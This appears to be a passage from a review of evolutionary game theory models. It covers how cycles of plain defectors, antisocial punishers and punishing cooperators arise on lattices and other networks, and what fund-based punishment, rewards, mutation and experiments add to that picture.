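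A small lattice was enough for that demonstration, but to measure the average shares at other values of β and γ, Szolnoki and Perc used lattices of 5,400 by 5,400 sites, or about 29 million players. They did so because plain defectors can be extremely rare, and a strategy that dies out in this model cannot return. If one player in 100,000 were a plain defector, the large lattice would contain about 290 of them, while the small one would usually contain none.

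What follows an extinction depends on who disappears.

| Dies out first | Remaining strategies | Final state | Average payoff per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | P_D and P_C | P_D | 0 |
| P_C | D and P_D | D or P_D, by drift | 0 |
| P_D | P_C and D | P_C | 2 |

Two of the three ways the cycle can end eliminate cooperation. The rarest strategy is the most likely to disappear by chance, and if that strategy is D, P_D takes over directly. Cooperation in this phase therefore cannot last long without plain defectors, even though they contribute nothing.

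### Which strategy survives a broken cycle

Theorists have studied broken cycles mostly in well-mixed populations where every invasion is unconditional. Szolnoki and colleagues report that in such a population two of the three strategies die out after a time proportional to the population's size. The survivor is usually the strategy that invades most slowly, a pattern called the "law of the weakest". *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species* (2008) finds that this law mostly holds above about 100 individuals, and that the probability of it holding approaches one as the population grows.

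The order in which strategies disappear explains why. According to *Fixation properties of rock-paper-scissors games in fluctuating populations* (2019), a chance fluctuation first eliminates one strategy, and the weakest then quickly wipes out its prey. At low γ, D is the weakest because it invades P_D very slowly, so P_C should disappear first and D should then eliminate P_D. In the punishment game this last step fails, because plain defectors have no advantage over antisocial punishers once P_C is gone. The outcome then depends on which of the two is more common when P_C disappears, and this will usually be P_D because D is so rare. This fits the takeover by P_D that Szolnoki and Perc found at the lowest costs, though their lattice is very different from a well-mixed population.

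Very small populations follow a different rule. With one player of each strategy, the first invasion eliminates one strategy, and the strategy not involved usually beats the winner. Punishing cooperators (P_C) therefore survive if plain defectors (D) invade antisocial punishers (P_D) first, and P_D survives if P_C invades D first. The exception is when P_D invades P_C first. The two P_D players and one D player that remain earn the same, so P_D takes over with a probability of two thirds and D with a probability of one third. In both very small and very large populations, cooperation does better the faster D replaces P_D.

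A broken cycle can also end in cooperation. In *The survival of the weakest in a biased donation game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied cooperators, defectors and a strategy called T, which donates to cooperators and other T players but not to defectors. Defectors beat cooperators, cooperators beat T, and T beats defectors. T was the weakest of the three when its players donated little to one another and a lot to cooperators. On a lattice of 600 by 600 sites, the regions where the three strategies kept replacing one another died out, and isolated clusters of T that no cooperator had reached then slowly displaced the defectors. The P_C cluster inside a region of plain defectors also survived by chance, but T beats defectors without help, so it does not need a second condition to spread.

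### What the cycle does to average payoff

A population may be badly off even if all three strategies survive. Han, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation versus social welfare*, point out that the mechanisms that promote cooperation often impose costs on individuals or institutions. In an extreme case on the lattice of Wang and colleagues, a donation costs a tenth of its benefit and T players give one another a tenth of the normal amount. Everyone ends up cooperating, but each pair gains only a tenth of what two ordinary cooperators would.

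Punishment also lowers the population's total payoff, because the fine goes to nobody. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) write in *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* that it "destroys value twice over". They simulated a prisoner's dilemma on a lattice with players who punish defectors and players who reward cooperators. Punishment increased cooperation more than reward did, but reward increased the total payoff more. Defectors survived at every setting they mapped, so the punishers kept paying to punish them. Defectors also survive in the D + P_D + P_C phase, where the antisocial punishers add further fines and costs.

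How much this takes from the population follows from the payoff formulas. In a group with p punishing cooperators, d plain defectors and q antisocial punishers, the average payoff is

p[(r − 1) − (β + γ)(d + 2q)/4]/5.

Antisocial punishers count double because they and the punishing cooperators fine each other. The table uses r = 3, β = 0.52 and γ = 0.065.

| Group | Average payoff | Average if nobody punished |
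|---|---|---|
| Five P_C | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Four P_C, one D | 1.48 | 1.60 |
| Four P_C, one P_D | 1.37 | 1.60 |
| Two P_C, three P_D | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| One P_C, four P_D | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| No P_C | 0 | 0 |

At r = 3, a group with any contributor in it is still better off than one with none whenever β + γ is below 1. When the sum is above 1, a lone contributor among four antisocial punishers lowers the group's total. At β = 0.8 and γ = 0.36, such a group averages −0.06. In Szolnoki and Perc's example, the cycle therefore always leaves people better off on average than universal defection would.

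Punishment also wastes little when the territories are large. On a straight border between P_C and P_D, the fines and costs total 4(β + γ), or 2.34, per site along the border, counting all five groups that each player belongs to. Each contributor adds 10 to the population's total payoff. If P_C and P_D held alternating stripes 20 sites wide, the average payoff would be 4.88 per player, compared with 5 if nobody punished and half the players still contributed. Ragged borders would waste more. Even so, the average payoff depends mainly on how many players contribute, and it would rise from 4.88 to 10 if P_C took over and nobody was left to punish.

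A higher γ can therefore raise the average payoff. If the stripes stay the same, raising γ by 0.05 lowers the average payoff by 0.01, which a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the share of contributors would offset. This reasoning depends on the presence of antisocial punishers. In the simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, which leave them out, cooperation fell as incentives became more costly to impose.

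*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) also finds that punishment raises the average payoff if cooperation is productive enough and the fine is large enough relative to its cost. In its model, players who punish defectors coexist with plain defectors. On the lattice with antisocial punishers, however, P_D gains ground when the fine costs too little to impose, so the ratio of fine to cost has an upper limit as well as a lower one.

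### What mutation might change

Szolnoki and Perc's model leaves out mutation, the random switching of strategies. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a little mutation makes a cycle more durable because it keeps bringing back whichever strategy is scarce. Szolnoki and colleagues describe a well-mixed version in which winners remove losers and survivors reproduce into the empty places. Without mutation, the population swings ever closer to having only one strategy. With mutation, the swings settle into a regular cycle or, above a threshold, die down. If removal and reproduction both happen at rate 1, the threshold is 1/24, or about 0.04. *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations* (2015) finds a stable cycle for every pattern of mutation it considers, including one in which only one strategy mutates, and only into one other. The cycle persists even as the mutation rate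 approaches zero. *Oscillatory Dynamics in Rock-Paper-Scissors Games with Mutations* (2009) reports that chance adds lasting but irregular oscillations in finite populations.

Mutation could restore some lost strategies in the punishment cycle far more easily than others. If an antisocial punisher on the border with P_C mutated into a plain defector, it would earn 0.11 more than its neighbours there, so D could come back from a single mutant. A lone punishing cooperator would spread much less easily. At β = 0.52 and γ = 0.065, a neighbour comparing payoffs with it would copy it about once in 700 times among plain defectors, and about once in 116,000 times among antisocial punishers. Rare mutation could repair the cycle after the loss of D if it acted before P_D overran the remaining contributors. After the loss of P_C, the population would probably have to wait a very long time for a new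 cluster of punishing cooperators.

Frequent mutation might do harm as well. It would scatter ordinary cooperators through the regions occupied by P_C, where they could spread by drift, although at r = 3.0 they cannot survive against defectors. It would also keep turning members of the protective layer into antisocial punishers. In well-mixed populations, Hauser and colleagues found that mutation rates of about 1 per cent or more cancel the benefit of punishment when every kind of punisher can arise. It is not known whether a lattice would withstand such rates. This would matter most at the costs where D is nearly extinct and the cycle most needs new defectors.

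## Cycles and punishment on other networks and under other rules

The cycle of plain defectors (D), antisocial punishers (P_D) and punishing cooperators (P_C) comes from a single model, in which individuals punish one another on a square lattice. Theorists have found cycles in many other models of punishment on networks. But in most of those models, players can fine only those who fail to contribute, so the cycles aren't evidence about whether cooperation can escape antisocial punishers. The few models that let defectors fine contributors are more relevant to that question.

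### Punishment funds on both sides

Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, gave contributors and defectors separate punishment funds. Players meet in groups of nine, and contributing to the public good costs 1 unit. Contributors can pay another unit into a prosocial fund (P_C), and defectors can pay a unit into an antisocial fund (P_D). Each fund multiplies its income by a factor ρ and spends the result on fines. It uses a share α to fine players on its own side who do not pay into it, and the rest to fine the other side.

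The targets split the fines, so each loses more when there are fewer of them. With ρ = 5 and α = 0.5, eight P_C in a group have a fund of 40. If the ninth player is a defector, that player loses 20, and the 20 reserved for punishing non-paying contributors goes unused. An ordinary cooperator (C) in the ninth place would also lose 20. A single P_C facing eight defectors takes only 0.31 from each.

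Starting from equal numbers of all four strategies, one strategy ends up dominating the population, and which one depends on r and ρ.

| | Low r | High r |
|---|---|---|
| Low ρ | D | C |
| High ρ | P_D | P_C |

In a mixed population with low ρ, contributors need an r of about 9, the size of the group. With high ρ, P_C can win at a much lower r. The outcome in a mixed population also depends on the starting shares, because for any r below 9, D, P_D and P_C are each stable once they dominate. The table shows only which of them wins from equal shares.

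Neither kind of punishment spreads unless the funds also fine non-payers on their own side. If α is too small, second-order free riders displace the payers. If α is close to 1, the funds spend too little on fining the other side, and punishment again disappears. Salahshour also varied the fee for joining a fund. Very small fees favoured P_D, very large ones left only non-punishers, and P_C did best when the fee was similar to the contribution. This resembles the lattice result that punishment must not be too cheap, but a higher fee here also buys a higher fine, whereas Szolnoki and Perc raised the punisher's cost and left the fine unchanged.

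A population of antisocial punishers is worse off than one of plain defectors. Everyone pays 1 into a fund for fines, but there is nobody to fine, so each player ends with −1 instead of 0. Nobody gains by stopping, because with the values above a lone non-payer would lose 20.

#### Why cooperation can win in a mixed population

P_C can win from equal shares in a mixed population, which is surprising because the two kinds of punishment cancel there. They cancel in this model too, in terms of average payoffs. In a population that is half P_C and half P_D, with r = 5, ρ = 5 and α = 0.5, both sides lose the same amount in fines on average, so P_C earns 0.44 less than P_D, the private loss from contributing.

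In this model, though, a player's expected number of offspring rises exponentially with its payoff, so a few very successful players can leave more offspring than many mediocre ones. The paper's formulas imply that P_C leaves about 2.6 times as many offspring as P_D in this population, despite earning less on average. About two thirds of P_C's offspring come from the one in seven groups where at least six of a player's eight companions are also P_C. In those groups, contributors share a large pool and the few antisocial punishers can do little harm. Under the replicator equation used earlier, where growth depends on average payoff, P_D would win from the same start. The paper presents its result as evidence that punishment can evolve without any other mechanism that favours cooperation, but the result relies on the exponential reproduction rule.

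#### The same funds on a lattice

Salahshour also simulated 40,000 players on a 200 by 200 lattice, where each player has eight neighbours. The same four phases appeared, with shifted boundaries. Network reciprocity allowed ordinary cooperators to survive at an r below 3 instead of about 9. Over most of the range, either kind of punishment evolved only at a higher ρ than in a mixed population. Where punishment evolved, P_C replaced P_D at a much lower r.

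The lattice makes it harder for punishment to evolve, but favours the prosocial kind when punishment does evolve. The main exception is close to the value of r at which ordinary cooperators begin to survive, where the ρ that P_C needs falls sharply.

Prosocial punishment can leave a population worse off than plain defection. In Salahshour (2020), *The evolution of punishing institutions*, an earlier version of the paper with more detail on the simulations, P_C won on the lattice at r as low as 1.72 with ρ = 5. Each member of a group of nine P_C gets a payoff of r − 2, because it contributes 1 to the public good and 1 to the fund. At r = 1.72 that is −0.28, compared with −1 in a population of antisocial punishers and 0 in a population of plain defectors.

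#### A succession that ends

In the 2020 version, at r = 2.2 and ρ = 3.2, antisocial punishers (P_D) spread first and leave only small islands of the other strategies. Islands of plain defectors then grow and displace P_D, because at this ρ the benefit of the fund does not make up for the fee. Finally, blocks of P_C surrounded by plain defectors expand until no plain defectors remain. P_D could have beaten P_C in direct contact, but plain defectors had already displaced it.

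This resembles what happened around the protective layer in Szolnoki and Perc's simulations. It supports their main idea, since plain defectors can also displace antisocial punishers in a model with funds instead of individual punishment, groups of nine instead of five, and a different reproduction rule. But Salahshour rightly calls the dynamics only "rock-paper-scissor like", because each strategy gives way to the next once, and then P_C stays. This model has no counterpart to the lasting D + P_D + P_C phase.

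P_C can sometimes spread without that help. At r = 1.9 and ρ = 5, blocks of P_C grew directly into P_D territory. In the model with individual punishment, this never happened at r = 3.0 for any fine or cost.

Another succession goes in the opposite direction. At r = 4 and ρ = 3.47, P_C eliminated both kinds of defector, then ordinary cooperators slowly took over P_C's territory. Plain defectors later returned in narrow bands among them. Punishers can therefore help ordinary cooperators even though ordinary cooperators displace them. At r = 2.8 and ρ = 1.4, punishing strategies died out quickly, but small islands of ordinary cooperators that had formed in their presence survived. Without punishers, ordinary cooperators would have died out at this r on a lattice of the same size.

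These simulations also included mutation, which Szolnoki and Perc left out. Each player's two decisions, whether to contribute and whether to pay into a fund, switched at random with a probability of 0.1 per cent, or 0.5 per cent in some runs. P_C could still take over, but both rates are below the rate of about 1 per cent that Hauser and colleagues found harmful in mixed populations.

### Rewards for one's own kind

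Salahshour also tried a version in which a fund with nobody to fine returns its money to those who paid. Punishment of both kinds then evolved at a lower ρ, even if the funds never fined non-payers, because paying into a fund became profitable in itself. The fund has already multiplied its income by ρ, so at ρ = 5, when everyone in a group has paid into the same fund, each gets back 5 for every unit paid, a net gain of 4. Antisocial punishers make this gain too, without contributing to the public good.

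Szolnoki and Perc (2015), in *Antisocial pool rewarding does not deter public cooperation*, studied pools that only reward. Contributors can pay 1 into a pool whose proceeds, multiplied by r₂, go only to contributors who paid. Defectors can run an identical pool for themselves. A player who is the only one to pay into a pool gets the unit back. Paying is therefore profitable whenever at least one other group member pays into the same pool, and the non-paying types die out.

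In a mixed population that starts with equal numbers, rewarding defectors win whenever r is below G, regardless of r₂. Larger rewards strengthen whichever strategy is already common. With r = 3 and groups of five, a lone rewarding defector among rewarding cooperators earns 2.4 while the others earn 1 + r₂, so the defector cannot invade once r₂ exceeds 1.4. But a lone rewarding cooperator among rewarding defectors earns −0.4 while they earn r₂ − 1, so raising r₂ widens the gap.

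On a square lattice, the same rewards help cooperation. Without them, contributors survive only when r is above 3.74, and this threshold falls steadily as r₂ rises. At r = 3.5, raising r₂ alone can turn a lattice full of rewarding defectors into one full of rewarding cooperators.

Rewards available to both strategies hurt defectors more because isolated players miss out on them, and defectors gain by infiltrating clusters while contributors gain by forming them. On a straight front, players on both sides collect a reward in four of their five groups, so the rewards favour neither side. An isolated player inside the other side's territory collects none. At r = 3.5, a lone defector in a cluster of contributors earns 14 and its neighbours earn 11.1. Rewards add 5(r₂ − 1) to each neighbour's payoff and nothing to the defector's, which eliminates its lead once r₂ is about 1.6. An isolated contributor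 among defectors also collects no rewards, but it would lose even without them.

The straight front also helps to explain why rewards, unlike fines, cannot save cooperation below a certain r. At that front, a contributor's lead over a rewarding defector is 11r/5 − 5, which falls to zero at an r of about 2.3, and rewards cannot change it. Fines can at least raise P_C's lead over plain defectors. The reward game has no plain defectors left to exploit, because refusing to pay into the pool lowers a player's payoff, so it has neither a protective layer nor a cycle.

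The 2015 paper's favorable result on rewards is also less general than its title suggests. Szolnoki and Perc cite an earlier model by Miguel dos Santos in which antisocial rewards can destroy cooperation, and note that non-payers could profit from the rewards in that model. In *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations*, dos Santos and Peña (2017) re-examined the lattice result with mixed strategies and weak selection, meaning that payoffs influence reproduction only slightly. They found that larger reward funds make prosocial rewarding easier to maintain but prevent it from invading, and that spatial structure can sometimes select against it.

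### Punishing according to payoff

In the models so far, a punisher always punishes. Ohdaira (2022), in *The probabilistic pool punishment proportional to the difference of payoff*, proposed a rule under which a player contributes to a punishment fund only when its neighbours earn more on average. It contributes with probability (P̄ − P)/P, where P is its own payoff and P̄ is its neighbours' average. A player who earns 2 among neighbours who average 3 contributes half of the time, and one whose neighbours average at least twice its payoff always contributes. The 2022 model fined only defectors. In simulations of 1,000 players on ring-shaped networks, with r = 3 and loners allowed, the rule sustained more punishers than earlier forms of pool punishment.

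*Probabilistic punishment proportional to the payoff difference* (Ohdaira, 2026) extended the idea to antisocial punishment by letting cooperators, defectors and loners all punish, each with a probability that depends on the payoff difference. It compared a regular ring lattice, a random network and a scale-free network, in which a few players have far more partners than the rest. Antisocial punishment gave no evolutionary advantage on any of them, and cooperators always prevailed. The final average payoff was higher than under earlier pool punishment and about the same as under peer punishment.

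The square lattice used earlier suggests how such a rule could stop defectors from punishing. On a straight front at r = 3 without fines, a defector at the border earns 4.2 and its four neighbours average 3.7, so under the 2022 formula it would never punish. The contributor facing it earns 5.8 while its neighbours average 6.3, so it would punish about 9 per cent of the time. A defector who exploits contributors usually earns more than the defectors behind it, so the rule gives it no reason to pay for fines.

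This result is encouraging but narrow. The 2026 model's rule determines how much each player punishes, so no strategy punishes contributors regardless of payoff, as the antisocial punishers in earlier models do. The model also has no separate types that contribute or defect without ever punishing, so it cannot contain the D + P_D + P_C cycle. It shows that antisocial punishment does little harm among people who punish only out of something like envy, but it does not cover punishment driven by revenge or a taste for dominance.

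Results on the scale-free network call for separate caution because, as Ohdaira explained for the version without antisocial punishment, the outcome depends largely on one individual. If the best-connected player is a punisher once the defectors have gone, its large income covers the cost of punishing and punishers prevail; if it is an ordinary cooperator, cooperators prevail. Each outcome occurred in about half of the simulations. On a lattice, a cluster of punishers has time to form in any of thousands of equivalent places, while a network with hubs may have only a few places that matter. None of these models lets players change partners, so it remains open how antisocial punishers would fare if others could leave them.

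### Plain defectors as protection without a network

Plain defectors can also protect cooperation in a mixed population, according to *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*. In its model, players meet in pairs and know each other's reputations, which are either good or bad. The central strategy helps partners with good reputations, passes on help it has received, and punishes partners with bad reputations. The population settles either on universal defection or on a stable mixture of this strategy and plain defectors.

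The defectors expose free riders, because a player who helps everybody, defectors included, gets a bad reputation and becomes a target. Without defectors, nobody could tell such a player from a punisher, and unconditional helpers could spread by drift. The paper argues that defectors also keep out antisocial punishers. On the lattice, by contrast, plain defectors keep antisocial punishers away by earning higher payoffs. The central strategy cannot invade a population of defectors while it is rare, so the cooperative mixture forms only if enough players use that strategy at the start. The model also assumes that nobody misjudges a reputation.

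### Cycles in which only contributors are safe

Many lattice models produce a different cycle, in which ordinary cooperators invade punishers, punishers invade defectors, and defectors invade ordinary cooperators. This cycle arises from second-order free riding alone. In the four models described next, no strategy fines contributors for contributing.

#### Funds and hired punishers

Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011), in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*, studied a punishment fund to which some contributors pay a fixed fee in every group, whether or not anyone defects. A defector loses β if its group contains at least one fund payer. Ordinary cooperators earn more than fund payers in the same group, so they invade the payers' territory even if the fee is tiny. Under individual punishment, cooperators lack this advantage where there are no defectors, because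 they and the punishers earn the same there.

At r = 2 and a fee of 0.01, raising the fine first lets fund payers survive alongside defectors, then fill the lattice. Raising it further brings back all three strategies in a cycle, in which fund payers become rarer as the fine increases. This happens because a heavier fine speeds up the fund payers' advance into defectors, which in a cycle benefits the free-riding cooperators. The fund can survive on this lattice without fining cooperators who don't pay into it, whereas in a well-mixed population it has to fine them to last.

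At r = 3.5 and for a narrow range of fines, defectors and fund payers coexist in a stable mixture, which takes the fund payers' place in the cycle. At somewhat higher fines, the oscillations grow until one strategy dies out. Fund payers take over if ordinary cooperators die out first, and defectors take over if fund payers die out first.

In *Mercenary punishment in structured populations*, Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2021) studied punishers who do not contribute. These hired punishers bear a fixed cost, fine defectors, and still share in the public good. The cycle follows from comparing what a player would earn from each strategy with the same four companions. At r = 3, contributing earns more than punishing if punishing costs more than 0.4. Punishing earns more than defecting if the fines a defector would suffer exceed the cost of punishing. With a fine of 0.4 per punisher and a cost of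 0.5, at least two of the companions must be punishers for this to hold. If none of them are, defecting earns the most.

At a fine of 0.4, as the cost of punishing rose, the lattice went from punishers only, to punishers with cooperators, to the cycle, and finally to defectors only. The outcome at the lowest cost was far from the best, because a population of only hired punishers produces nothing and still bears the cost of punishing. When everybody also paid a tax of 0.2 per group to the punishers, the cycle vanished, and at low fines punishers and defectors coexisted while cooperators died out.

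*Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2023) combines such a tax with four strategies, C, D, P_C and P_D. Here P_D is a defector who fines other defectors, like the hypocrites of Helbing and colleagues, and not an antisocial punisher. The paper reports the usual cycle of C, P_C and D, but no cycle of D, P_D and P_C. This result is not evidence against the cycle of Szolnoki and Perc, in which P_D fines cooperators.

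Their simulations do show a cycle restoring cooperation under worse conditions. With a high fine and a low tax, cooperators declined as r fell, until only defectors remained. As r fell further, cooperation reappeared as part of the cycle, and the share of punishing cooperators rose. A lower r helps defectors replace ordinary cooperators, and punishing cooperators in turn replace defectors.

#### Fines that adapt

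A cycle may keep cooperators alive, but defectors survive too. Perc and Szolnoki (2012), in *Self-organization of punishment in structured populations*, remark that defectors usually benefit most in models with punishment. They tested a rule that avoids the cycle. Contributors start without punishing anyone. Each time a defector converts a contributor, the remaining contributors in the convert's groups raise their fines by one step. When defectors stop spreading, the fines fall one step at a time.

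At r = 1.7, with punishment costing half as much as the fine, fixed fines led to a lasting cycle of punishers, defectors and free-riding cooperators, whereas adaptive fines eliminated the defectors. Punishers existed only along the border, where defectors were advancing, so free riders had no large territory of permanent punishers to exploit. The heavy local fines also straightened the border, which favours contributors on a lattice. But if punishing costs as much as the fine, cooperation still fails below an r of about 2.5.

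Only contributors can raise their fines in this model. If defectors could also raise theirs whenever contributors spread, both sides would punish hardest at the same border, and the advantage might cancel out, as it does between P_C and P_D with fixed fines. No study seems to have tested this.

### Leaving, and punishing the other camp

*Exit options sustain altruistic punishment and decrease the second-order free-riders* (2025) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which players can also exit, taking a small payoff and leaving their partner with nothing. In a well-mixed population, exiters undermine defection but do not help punishers. On networks, defectors, exiters and cooperators who punish can sustain one another in a cycle. Depending on the exit payoff, cooperators who do not punish may instead take the punishers' place, or either cycle may arise. A small change in the exit payoff could therefore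 remove the punishers while cooperation continues.

Rand and Nowak found that in a mixed population where loners can also punish, they use punishment to keep contributors out. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) applies this idea to politics. Its non-punishing public does not defend institutions and penalises those who do, which the paper compares to a loner punishing contributors. In one regime of the model, this public and the disruptors of institutions can each invade the other, which cannot happen in the basic cycle of cooperators, defectors and loners.

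Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Punishment in bipartite societies*, divided a population into two camps whose cooperators fine only defectors from the other camp. Balanced punishment between the camps supported cooperation, and worked better than fining every defector when fines and r were both low. When one camp punished more than the other, defectors exploited the less protected side and cooperation suffered. The camps are only labels, though, since groups still form at random. A natural next step would be to let the camps fine each other's contributors, which would more closely match feuds between real groups.

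### What simulations need and experiments have tried

Small simulations often miss these cycles. For one setting of the pool-punishment model, a random start on a lattice of 390 by 390 players ended with fund payers everywhere. Starting from large patches of each strategy produced the cycle, which displaced the fund payers when the two met. Szolnoki and colleagues estimated that a random start would need more than 1,500 players on a side to give the right answer. Perc and Szolnoki needed 7,000 on a side for their cycle. Lee and colleagues found the same error on small lattices, where punishers could win at a cost that should have made them lose, because cooperators, the only strategy that invades punishers, had died out by chance.

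Laboratory experiments are far smaller than these models. Hokkaido University's *Is punishment as effective as we think?* describes an experiment in which participants played 50 rounds of a social dilemma, some with new opponents each round. Defectors prevailed in the group whose opponents changed. The option to punish, a separate action, seemed to reduce the incentive to cooperate. One of the researchers suggested that punishment is common in real life because a dominant side can often punish without provoking retaliation. The team advised against extrapolating far beyond the laboratory.

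*Low-cost, high-impact altruistic punishment promotes cooperation cascades in human social networks* (Bond, 2019) reports results more favourable to punishment. It analyses existing laboratory experiments as a network, linking participants who had played together. Cooperation spread from person to person in every version of the game, but it lasted for more rounds and reached further when punishment cost the punisher little and the target a lot. This fits models in which only defectors are fined, but on a lattice with antisocial punishers, very low punishment costs let the antisocial punishers win.

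In *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024) had 496 people in four rural Colombian communities play games with people they knew, to test whether they treated one another according to social standing. In *Punishment is slower than cooperation or defection in online network games*, Dewey, Ando and colleagues (2024) measured how long decisions take. None of these studies was designed to test whether defectors, antisocial punishers and punishing cooperators displace one another in a cycle.

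A laboratory could hardly reproduce the whole cycle, which took 10,000 players and thousands of rounds even in a small demonstration, but it could test the individual steps, as Semmann and colleagues did for the cycle with loners. The step from antisocial punisher to plain defector is the doubtful one. In Szolnoki and Perc's example of the cycle, a plain defector beside a territory of P_C earns only 0.11 more than an antisocial punisher would in its place, which few participants would notice. At a fine of 0.8 and a cost of 0.36, the difference is 0.63. If participants kept punishing contributors even then, the layer that protects cooperation in the simulations would be unlikely to form among people.
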